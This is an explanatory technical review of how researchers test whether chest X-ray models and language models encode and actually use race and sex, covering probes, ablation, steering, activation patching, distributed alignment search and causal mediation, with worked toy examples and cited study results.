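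Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, offered the explanation that networks can recognise race. The team published a revised version the next year as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Networks trained specifically to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same source, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. The obvious explanations did not account for this accuracy, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build about 0.65. Networks could still predict race after the team filtered out everything but fine texture, even though the team's radiologists could no longer tell that some of the pictures were X-rays.

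These results concern networks that the team trained to detect race. The 2021 preprint also tested a network trained to detect disease. The team replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race and kept the other weights frozen, which amounts to a linear probe on the second-to-last layer. The probe reached AUCs of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The main text of the 2022 version omits this experiment, but Gichoya and colleagues still wrote that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. They based this on their own results and the unequal errors that others had reported, and acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities themselves.

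The probe does not support the second half of the quoted conclusion, about decision making. The team chose the new last layer's weights to predict race as well as possible. They did not examine the original last layer's weights, which were different.

### The reply from Glocker and colleagues

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, made this objection in detail. They illustrated it with a network that sorts objects by colour. The objects also differ in shape, and an observer wants to know whether shape matters to the network. They distinguish three possibilities:

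- In scenario A, colour and shape depend on separate features, and the network has kept only the one for colour. A probe for shape fails.
- In scenario B, both tasks draw on the same features but combine them differently. A probe for shape can succeed perfectly although shape is irrelevant to the network's answer, as in the screener that stores x1 and x2.
- In scenario C, the answers themselves are related, for example because most of the blue objects are circles. A probe for shape succeeds, and the network may be using shape to judge colour.

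A successful probe rules out scenario A but cannot distinguish B from C, however high its score. Glocker and colleagues therefore call success necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model uses the information. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every real case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

They then measured how easily false alarms arise. Their experiments, which they first reported in a preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), used the same samples as *Reading Race*. These came from two public collections, CheXpert, with 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients, and MIMIC-CXR, with 183,207 scans of 43,209 patients. The team trained one disease detector on all patients and another on White patients only. For comparison, they took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary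 photographs, and a network with random weights. A probe for race on each network gave these AUCs on CheXpert:

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet network | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did almost as well on the ImageNet network as on the disease detector, even though the ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray and so could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. Even the network with random weights preserved enough of the image for the probe to clearly beat chance. For sex, the team replaced the detector trained on White patients with one trained on male patients, and the probe's AUC exceeded 0.90 on the ImageNet network and both disease detectors. These comparisons show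 that the original probe result is only weak evidence that the disease detector uses race. They do not rule out that it does, since one network can use information that other networks encode but don't use.

To test whether the disease detector used race and sex, Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together. Training on race and sex did not visibly improve disease detection. The new network did about as well as the ordinary detector, with an AUC of 0.86 rather than 0.87 for ruling out any abnormality in CheXpert. Of the directions along which its internal states varied most, the first mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. These directions are perpendicular by construction, so this separation suggests an arrangement like scenario B. In the ordinary disease detector, race and sex formed no obvious pattern along the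 direction for disease.

Some evidence pointed the other way. The team rebalanced the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. On CheXpert, this removed the differences in errors for images with no abnormality. But the detector still did worse at finding pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, and statistical tests found an association between race and its output. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had found no strong evidence that the detector used race, and warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

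### Whether stronger encoding goes with unfairness

If networks use what a probe can read, networks that encode race more strongly should treat racial groups more unequally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another.

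The two measures rose together, with a correlation of 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung, and 0.81 for the combination of sex and race in identifying healthy patients. The researchers conclude that networks use demographic shortcuts, but acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it. When they chose a network for use on data from other hospitals, picking the one with the weakest demographic encoding led to smaller gaps between groups than picking the one with the smallest gap on the original data.

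A correlation of this kind is better evidence that a network uses the encoded information than a single probe is, but it has other possible explanations. Training settings that make a network retain more detail from the image could strengthen its encoding of race and separately change how its errors are distributed. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and warped the training images, after which probes found less demographic information and the disparity in error rates fell by 5% for race and 22% for sex. Here too, the weaker encoding may not be the reason for the smaller disparity, because the distortions changed everything that the network learned.

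Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that how strongly a model encodes an attribute can be a poor guide to how unfair the model is. They worked mainly with age. A probe on each of three ordinary disease detectors predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years, modestly better than the 13.6 years from guessing the average age for everybody. A network trained specifically to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years.

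Brown and colleagues then trained networks on two altered datasets, one with the link between age and fluid around the lungs removed and one with it exaggerated. They compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe could not have told the two kinds apart. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained without the link, and by 47% in networks trained with the exaggerated link.

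They instead varied the strength of encoding themselves, by rewarding or penalising the network during training for states from which age could be predicted, and checked whether unfairness changed with it. For acne, a network encoded age strongly and performed much worse on older patients, but changing the encoding made no systematic difference to the unfairness, so something else was probably responsible. For race and enlarged hearts in CheXpert, unfairness did rise with the strength of encoding, with a correlation of 0.47 across 123 networks. This is the best evidence among these earlier studies that race affected a diagnosis, but it compares separately trained networks and does not show how any one network uses its states.

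### A foundation model and three radiologists

Those experiments used networks built to detect a few conditions from labelled images, so they are now mostly of historical interest as descriptions of what medical AI can do. More recently, researchers have turned to *foundation models*, which learn from very large datasets before other people adapt them to many tasks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels.

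On 666 images from CheXpert, CheXzero was at least about as accurate as three radiologists for the conditions the team examined most closely, but how often it missed disease differed more between groups. The team also selected 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race. A linear probe on CheXzero's second-to-last layer reached AUCs of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. Three other radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged sex fairly well from the same images but judged race barely better than chance.

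The comparison is uneven because the probe had learned from labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no training in the task. It does show that CheXzero's states contain information about race that radiologists do not normally extract from an X-ray. The study did not test whether CheXzero uses this information when diagnosing disease. Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong encoding could explain the missed diagnoses, but finding both in one model does not show that the encoding causes the missed diagnoses.

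### Encoding and use measured separately

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the encoding and use of patient characteristics, as well as unequal performance, on the same internal states. They ran 230,697 images of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR through six foundation models that had not trained on those images. They considered 24 characteristics, including sex, race, age and various illnesses, and ten findings that a radiologist might report, such as fluid in the lungs. That gave 1,440 combinations of model, characteristic and finding.

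For each combination, Kim and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to detect the finding from the model's states. They then removed the characteristic from the states by *residualization*. For a characteristic with two values, this roughly means shifting the states until both groups have the same average. They trained a new classifier on the altered states and recorded how much lower its AUC was than the first classifier's. They call this drop the finding's *dependence* on the characteristic.

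| Characteristic | Encoding (AUC of a probe) | Average drop in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, but removing it made almost no difference. Race ranked 14th of 24 characteristics for dependence, while heart failure ranked first, although it was harder to read than sex or race. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding among these patients, measured by an odds ratio, accounted for about half of the variation in dependence. Adding the strength of encoding explained less than one further percentage point. The ranking of characteristics was nearly identical in all six models, although their designs and training differed widely.

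The performance gaps between racial groups did not correspond to the models' dependence on race either. For each finding, Kim and colleagues measured the difference in AUC between the racial groups with the best and worst results. This gap averaged 0.069 across nine models, including CheXzero and two others that had trained on overlapping data, and was dozens of times larger than the drop from removing race. In the six main models, removing race reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079, whether or not race was removed. CheXzero had a gap of 0.059 but a dependence on race of just 0.0013.

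Part of that gap is probably noise, because the difference between the best and worst of four groups is always positive and some of the groups were small. The groups' AUCs were nearly equal when averaged over all findings, between 0.752 and 0.767. Kim and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap mainly to differences in how often each group has a finding and how the finding looks on the image.

Of all the X-ray studies, this one separates encoding from use most clearly, but its measure of use is narrow. The researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so a small drop in AUC shows that a classifier can perform nearly as well without the characteristic, not that the original classifier did not use it. AUC also measures only how well a classifier ranks patients with the finding above those without it. If the toy screener subtracted 0.3 for a name typical of G, although members of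 G do the job just as well as others, removing the name would improve the ranking. Measured dependence would then be negative, even though the name had been lowering people's scores. Like Harding's use criterion, the measure counts only use that helps with the task.

The removal was also incomplete. A small nonlinear network could still read sex from the altered states with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only to measure *linear* use. When they repeated the test on five characteristics using nonlinear removal, sex and race still had the smallest effects, though these were no longer quite zero. They also left the foundation models' weights unchanged, whereas hospitals often use models trained further for a specific task.

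*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) found similar evidence in written pathology reports. Few features helped to predict both a cancer's location and the patient's race, and those that did contributed far more to predicting location. Deleting them changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points, but the results for smaller groups varied too much to support a conclusion.

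### What a failed probe shows

The probe's loss gives only a lower bound on information, so a probe's failure never proves that the information is missing. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1 at random, and a person belongs to G exactly when the numbers differ. Neither number alone helps predict membership. A linear probe trained on this state will give everyone a 50% probability of belonging to G, while a small nonlinear probe can learn the rule and be right every time. In a real example, Kim and colleagues removed what a linear probe relies on from the X-ray states, and a nonlinear network could still recover sex and race.

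In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained linear and small nonlinear probes on the final states of many language models, using eight text datasets labelled for gender, ethnicity, dialect and other group characteristics. Overall, the linear probes did as well as the nonlinear ones or very slightly better. On a set of biographies whose pronouns indicate gender, linear probes identified gender almost perfectly for every family of models.

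The nonlinear probes did clearly better on two datasets, one of tweets labelled for African-American English and the other, Jigsaw, of online comments labelled for the groups they mention. They also did better on certain models, including all the DeBERTa models and one small Llama model, but not on other Llama models. The probes trained on Jigsaw kept their advantage on other datasets, so it did not come only from fitting quirks in the labels. Jigsaw was also by far the largest dataset, and nonlinear probes need more examples to learn from.

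Linear probes did poorly on two collections of hate speech labelled by target group, and using a nonlinear probe did not solve the problem. Schröder and colleagues give three possible reasons for poor results: the model may not represent the characteristic well, the labels may be inconsistent, or the probe may be too simple. A low score is consistent with any of these. The choice of layer can also matter. One family of OpenAI models gave the best results otherwise but did no better than chance on dialect. The researchers suspect that the information was present in earlier layers but lost by the last one.

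Different methods can also disagree about the same states. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) applied 13 methods for detecting demographic information to X-ray models, comparing patients with the same diagnosis. On CheXpert, an average of 6.6 methods detected sex and 6.3 detected race. Three methods reported a signal in every case, while on average fewer than four of the other ten detected either attribute. A team using only one of those ten could easily have reported that the states contained no information about sex or race.

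Sometimes the input itself contains little information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race much less accurately, and even less so at other hospitals. The researchers concluded that any success in predicting race came from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

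A failed linear probe is most informative just before the output. The last layer of a disease detector is a weighted sum, so it cannot use information that no weighted sum can extract. If a well-trained linear probe finds no trace of race in that layer's input, the last layer is not using race, but an earlier layer may already have done so. Suppose the upstream part of the screener subtracts 0.3 from h1 for a name typical of G and then discards h2. If members of G are better qualified by an average of 0.21, the two groups end up with the same average h1, and a linear probe on what remains finds nothing, even though every applicant with such a name lost 0.3.

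## Changing the state to see whether the output changes

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read by changing the state while the network is running and comparing the new output with the old one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units closely followed whether a review was positive or negative. Holding that unit at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. This showed that the later layers used the unit, which the correlation alone could not show.

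### Four ways to edit a state

Suppose the toy screener now has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, so a name typical of G adds 0.3 to the score. Applicants A and B are equally qualified, with h1 = 0.5, but only A has a name typical of G. Their states are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), so their scores are 0.8 and 0.5. If the pass mark is 0.6, only A passes. In the formulas below, *h* is the original state, *h′* is the edited state, and φ is a direction of length 1, here (0, 1).

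*Ablation by projection* removes whatever part of the state lies along φ:

h′ = h − (φ·h)φ

The researcher calculates how far the state lies along φ and subtracts that amount of φ. A's state becomes (0.5, 0) and B's stays the same, so both now score 0.5 and fail. To remove a subspace, the researcher repeats this for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

*Steering* adds a multiple of some vector *e*:

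h′ = h + αe

Researchers usually calculate *e* by subtracting one group's average state from another's. The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. With e = (0, 1) and α = 1, B's score rises to 0.8. Steering pushes every state by the same amount, so A's state becomes (0.5, 2), which no real applicant could produce.

*Affine editing* moves every state to the same chosen point along φ. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, chose the midpoint between two groups. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average states, then

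m = ½(φ·μ₊ + φ·μ₋)

h′ = h − (φ·h − m)φ

To find φ, they subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They then edited the state at every layer and every position in the text. In the toy example, the average h2 is 1 for one kind of name and 0 for the other, so *m* is 0.5. The edit moves applicants A and B to (0.5, 0.5), where both score 0.65 and pass. Ablation, which is the same edit with *m* set to 0, also treats A and B equally but rejects them both.

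An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, copies part of the state from one input into another. The network processes a source input *s* and a target input *t*, and the researcher builds a new state for the target:

h′ = P⊥h(t) + P h(s)

Here P keeps only the part of a state that lies in the chosen subspace, and P⊥ keeps everything else. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) used this formula to exchange information about race between applicants. In the toy example, suppose the source has state (0.9, 1) and the target is B. B's new state is (0.5, 1), and B's score rises to 0.8. Copying the source's whole state would have raised the score to 1.2, but part of that rise would come from the source's better qualifications.

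| Edit | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ablation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steering with α = 1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Affine editing to the midpoint | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Interchange with the other kind of name | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If *b* were 0, every score in the table would be 0.50.

Interchange can also test a precise prediction of the new output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that adds three numbers, and hypothesize that one of its layers stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces that layer's state with its state for 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis, even if it differs from the original output of 6.

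### Searching for the subspace

In the earlier version of the screener that stores x1 = h1 + h2 and x2 = h1 − h2, copying x1 from the source into B's state would change both h1 and h2, and B's score would rise to 1.41. To change only the name, the researcher has to replace the part of B's state along the direction (1, −1)/√2 with the source's, which gives the correct score of 0.8. We know this direction in advance in the toy, but real states have thousands of dimensions, so researchers need a way to search for such directions.

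*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does this by trial and error. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, *k*.
2. Run the network on a source and a target, and rotate both states with the same matrix R, which is random at first.
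3. Replace the first *k* numbers of the target's rotated state with the source's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what it should be if only the attribute had changed, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, never changing the network's own weights.

Step 4 requires a correct answer for each pair. Nguyen and Tan used the model's own answer to a profile with the target's qualifications and the source's name. They were therefore searching for a subspace where an exchange has the same effect as changing the name. A later method, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to exchange.

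*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how well the subspace works on new pairs:

IIA = (number of pairs where the exchange gives the correct output) / (number of pairs)

This number can be misleading if the attribute rarely affects the decision. If changing the name would reverse the decision in only 10% of pairs, an exchange that did nothing would score 90%. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tan balanced their pairs so that each kind of change, such as from "no" to "yes", was equally common.

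Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that received two pairs of objects and classified the pairs as alike if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. A search that tried only whole groups of units reached 60%.

They then tested a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, where the sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100%, this time for a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other. But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each of which only recorded which word was present. A "race subspace" with a high IIA might likewise store only names.

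### Direct and indirect effects

An attribute can affect a model's output in several ways, and *causal mediation analysis* measures how much of the effect passes through one part of the network, called the *mediator*. The method comes from research on people. For example, a drug may cure a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, it is a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to apply the method to the internal states of language models, which they did to study gender.

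One of their examples is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Let y(w, z) be this ratio when the prompt contains the word *w* and the mediator has the value it normally takes for the word *z*. Then

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

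direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" but holds the mediator at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which keeps the word "nurse" but gives the mediator the value it would have for "man".

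Vig and colleagues filled 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations. The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112, compared with 0.12 in an untrained copy. In another test, about whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Changing about 4% of the individual units likewise had as much effect as changing all the units. But the units worked in combination, and when they were changed one at a time, their indirect effects added up to only 4. Testing them only individually would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

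The total effect measures more than bias. Any competent model should respond when "nurse" is changed to "man", because "man" specifies a gender and "nurse" does not. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", but its total effect would still be 12.1 if its ratio for "man" was 13.1. The experiment is better evidence about which parts of GPT-2 carry gender information to the choice of pronoun.

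Mediation analysis can also reveal effects that cancel. Suppose that, for a name typical of G, the toy screener adds 0.3 to the score through h2, but its upstream part also lowers h1 by 0.3. The indirect effect through h2 is +0.3 (measured as a simple difference), the direct effect is −0.3 and the total effect is zero. A *name-swap test*, which compares outputs for inputs that differ only in the name, would show no difference. Ablating h2 would create a disparity of 0.3.

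### Harding's test of use

Harding combines probes and interventions in a formal version of her use criterion. She asks what would happen to the system's performance if the state lost its information about a property Z but otherwise stayed the same. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part decodes this information. Harding's solution is to consider every probe that is successful and could plausibly resemble the downstream part's way of decoding. The edit *a* must make all of those probes less certain about Z:

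H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here g(h) is the set of probabilities that a probe *g* calculates from the state, and H is their entropy. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property Y almost unchanged:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The system uses the information about Z if an edit that meets both conditions makes the system perform worse at the task "in an expected way".

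The toy example shows why the choice of edit matters. The best probe gives A an 89% probability of belonging to G and B an 18% probability. Ablation sets h2 to 0 for everyone, so the probe gives A the same 18% as B. Nothing changes for B, so the first condition fails. The midpoint edit sets h2 to 0.5, where a linear probe gives both applicants a 57% probability. The entropy rises from 0.50 bits for A and 0.68 bits for B to 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

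Harding adds the words "in an expected way" because an edit can damage the model in ways unrelated to Z. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model uses the information that "man" is singular, removing that information should bring the probabilities to about 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the edit, its performance may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

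Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, which takes little compute because the probes can all use the same recorded states. To judge how much an edit can acceptably disturb other properties, researchers can compare it with random edits of the same size. They can also choose inputs where two properties that usually occur together do not.

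The final part of the test is unsuited to detecting bias because it does not count cases where the system uses a representation in a way that worsens its performance. If members of G do the job as well as others, removing the 0.3 bonus would improve the ranking, even though the bonus is the only reason A passed and B failed. An auditor can keep Harding's conditions on the edit but should measure the change in each person's output, S(h′) − S(h), whether or not performance falls.

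The auditor also has to check individual scores, because an average can hide the effect. In the toy example, 45 of every 100 applicants have names typical of G. The midpoint edit lowers each of their scores by 0.15 and raises each of the other 55 by 0.15, so the average rises by only 0.015.

### From removing a direction to erasing an attribute

Researchers were removing demographic information from states years before Harding wrote, mostly to reduce bias. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with lists of numbers that each represent a single word. They found a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". They then used the ablation formula above to remove the part of each occupation word's list that lay along that direction, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

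Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that removing one direction reduced the bias on the measure that Bolukbasi's team used, but left much of the gender information in place. Words with the same stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together, and a classifier could learn from these groupings which gender a word had originally leaned towards.

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues responded in 2020 with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). They trained a linear probe for the attribute, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes failed. Harding explains that INLP only approximates the edit her test requires. It can leave information about the attribute behind, as Ravfogel's team found when a nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute afterwards. It also damages other properties that depend on directions overlapping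 with the removed ones.

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes all linear information about gender or race in one step while changing the states as little as possible. It gives every group the same average state. No linear probe can then distinguish the groups, because a probe's score is a weighted sum of the state's values, and groups with the same average state have the same average score whatever the weights.

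A nonlinear probe may still succeed. Suppose h2 is either −1 or 1, equally often, for members of G, and always 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but squaring h2 separates them perfectly. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could do the same. To rule this out, an eraser would have to make the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. The linear removal that Kim and colleagues applied to X-ray states matched only the averages, so a nonlinear probe could still detect sex and race afterwards.

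Karvonen and Marks also note that earlier erasure methods need many labelled examples and were designed mainly for models that summarise a whole text in one state. Today's chatbots have a state at every position in the text, and nobody has labelled each position by how much it reveals about race. Karvonen and Marks therefore used the simpler difference between averages and applied their edit everywhere.

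Even perfectly erasing gender or race at one layer cannot undo a penalty that an earlier layer has already applied to h1. LEACE can also hide such a penalty because it makes the group averages equal.

### How an intervention can mislead

An edit can change the output by disturbing something other than the attribute. Suppose *b* = 0, so the name has no effect on the score, but members of G in the probe's training data are better qualified than others. The probe will rely partly on qualifications, and its direction might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Ablating this direction changes A's state from (0.5, 1) to (−0.16, 0.12), and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.16. A careless researcher would conclude that the screener had been using the name. Checking Harding's second condition would reveal the mistake, because the output of a probe for qualifications would also change greatly after the edit.

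When Nguyen and Tan removed the subspace they had found for race from the states of Gemma, a small Google model, it rejected every job applicant. It also rejected every applicant when they removed 500 randomly chosen dimensions, so the first result is little evidence about the role of race. Karvonen and Marks used a test of general knowledge to check whether their midpoint edit caused wider damage. The edit lowered one model's score by 0.1 percentage points and another's by 3.7.

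An edit can also push a state outside its normal range. Suppose the screener stores the name as 10 or 11 instead of 0 or 1, and the downstream part subtracts 10 before multiplying by 0.3. Ablation sets the number to 0, so everybody loses at least 3 points and fails. The midpoint, 10.5, gives A and B the same 0.65 as before. Karvonen and Marks found that ablating demographic directions left some Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because these models have unusually large activations. Their midpoint edit avoided this failure. But a midpoint can also be unusual. No applicant has a name value of 10.5, and a nonlinear network may respond to such a value in unexpected ways.

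In an interchange, both parts of the state come from real inputs, so each stays within its usual range, though the combination may be new. Harding raises a different concern, that the researcher has to assume the network represented the source input correctly. If the network represented the source applicant's race incorrectly, the interchange copies the error.

Interventions can also miss a real effect. Suppose the screener keeps a second copy of the name in h3 and adds 0.3 if *either* copy is 1. Ablating h2 alone then leaves the output unchanged, and the researcher may conclude that the name does not matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work on language models in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled others. Li and colleagues note that several layers of a transformer may read and write the same information,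 so an edit may have to change several layers to work.

Makelov and colleagues' own discovery is a subspace that appears to carry an attribute to the output although the network never uses it that way. Imagine a screener with three numbers:

score = h1 + 0·h2 + 0.6·h3

The name determines h2, but h2 has no effect on the score. The third number, h3, would affect the score, but it is 0 for every applicant. Changing the name therefore never changes the score. Now take the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 and do an interchange from someone with a typical name to B, whose state is (0.5, 0, 0). For a single direction, the interchange formula becomes

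h′ = h(t) + (v·h(s) − v·h(t))v

The source's projection onto v is 1/√2 and B's is 0, so the edit adds (0, 0.5, 0.5) to B's state. The score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, exactly as it would if the screener gave a bonus for the name. But v combines two unrelated numbers. The first, h2, differs between the applicants but has no effect on the score, while h3 can change the score but is the same for everyone, so exchanging either one alone does nothing.

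DAS is vulnerable to this illusion because it searches for whatever direction produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a language model that completed sentences about one person giving something to another. DAS found a direction in one layer that seemed to store the order of the two names, although earlier research had shown that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside the layers that process each position separately, because much of the activity there has no effect on later layers. They also found a direction that did carry the order of the names, and confirmed it by tracing which components wrote and read it.

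They consider the running total between layers less prone to the illusion. Nguyen and Tan searched there for their race subspace, which makes their result more credible. But they did not trace which components use the subspace, and its 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, gave the search a lot of freedom.

The search is even less constrained if it isn't limited to rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version of DAS in which any reversible function can convert the state to new coordinates before the exchange. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. We would then learn nothing about the network from a perfect score, because the function could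 produce the match by itself, even when the search is for a race variable in a screener that ignores race.

Limiting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without that limit. The limit assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences store some information nonlinearly, but it reports no known case in a large pretrained language model where such information affected the output. A linear search is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying race and gender in language models, although it could miss information stored nonlinearly.

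Even a linear search can succeed in a very large network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs of objects. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because it could search over so many random connections. A researcher who reports a race subspace in a trained model should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy.

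## Experiments on language models that judge people

Several research teams have used these interventions on language models that decide whom to interview, hire or admit. They usually run a name-swap test first, because if the model's answers don't differ, there is little point in searching its internal states for a cause.

### How much a name changes the decision

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a name-swap test on fourteen models from eight companies. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles to go with them. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names. Some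 of the results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

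In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured them by slightly more. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. The largest gap in the other direction was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

More decisions changed with the name than these averages show. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since any small change to the text can change a close decision.

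A model can also treat all groups alike and still answer differently when race or gender is mentioned. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared two models' answers with and without race and gender in the text. They used 65 scenarios, such as loan applications and promotions, with every combination of two genders and four races, and measured the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Including race and gender shifted the log odds by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and 3.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Shifts of this size can turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% and 98%, respectively.

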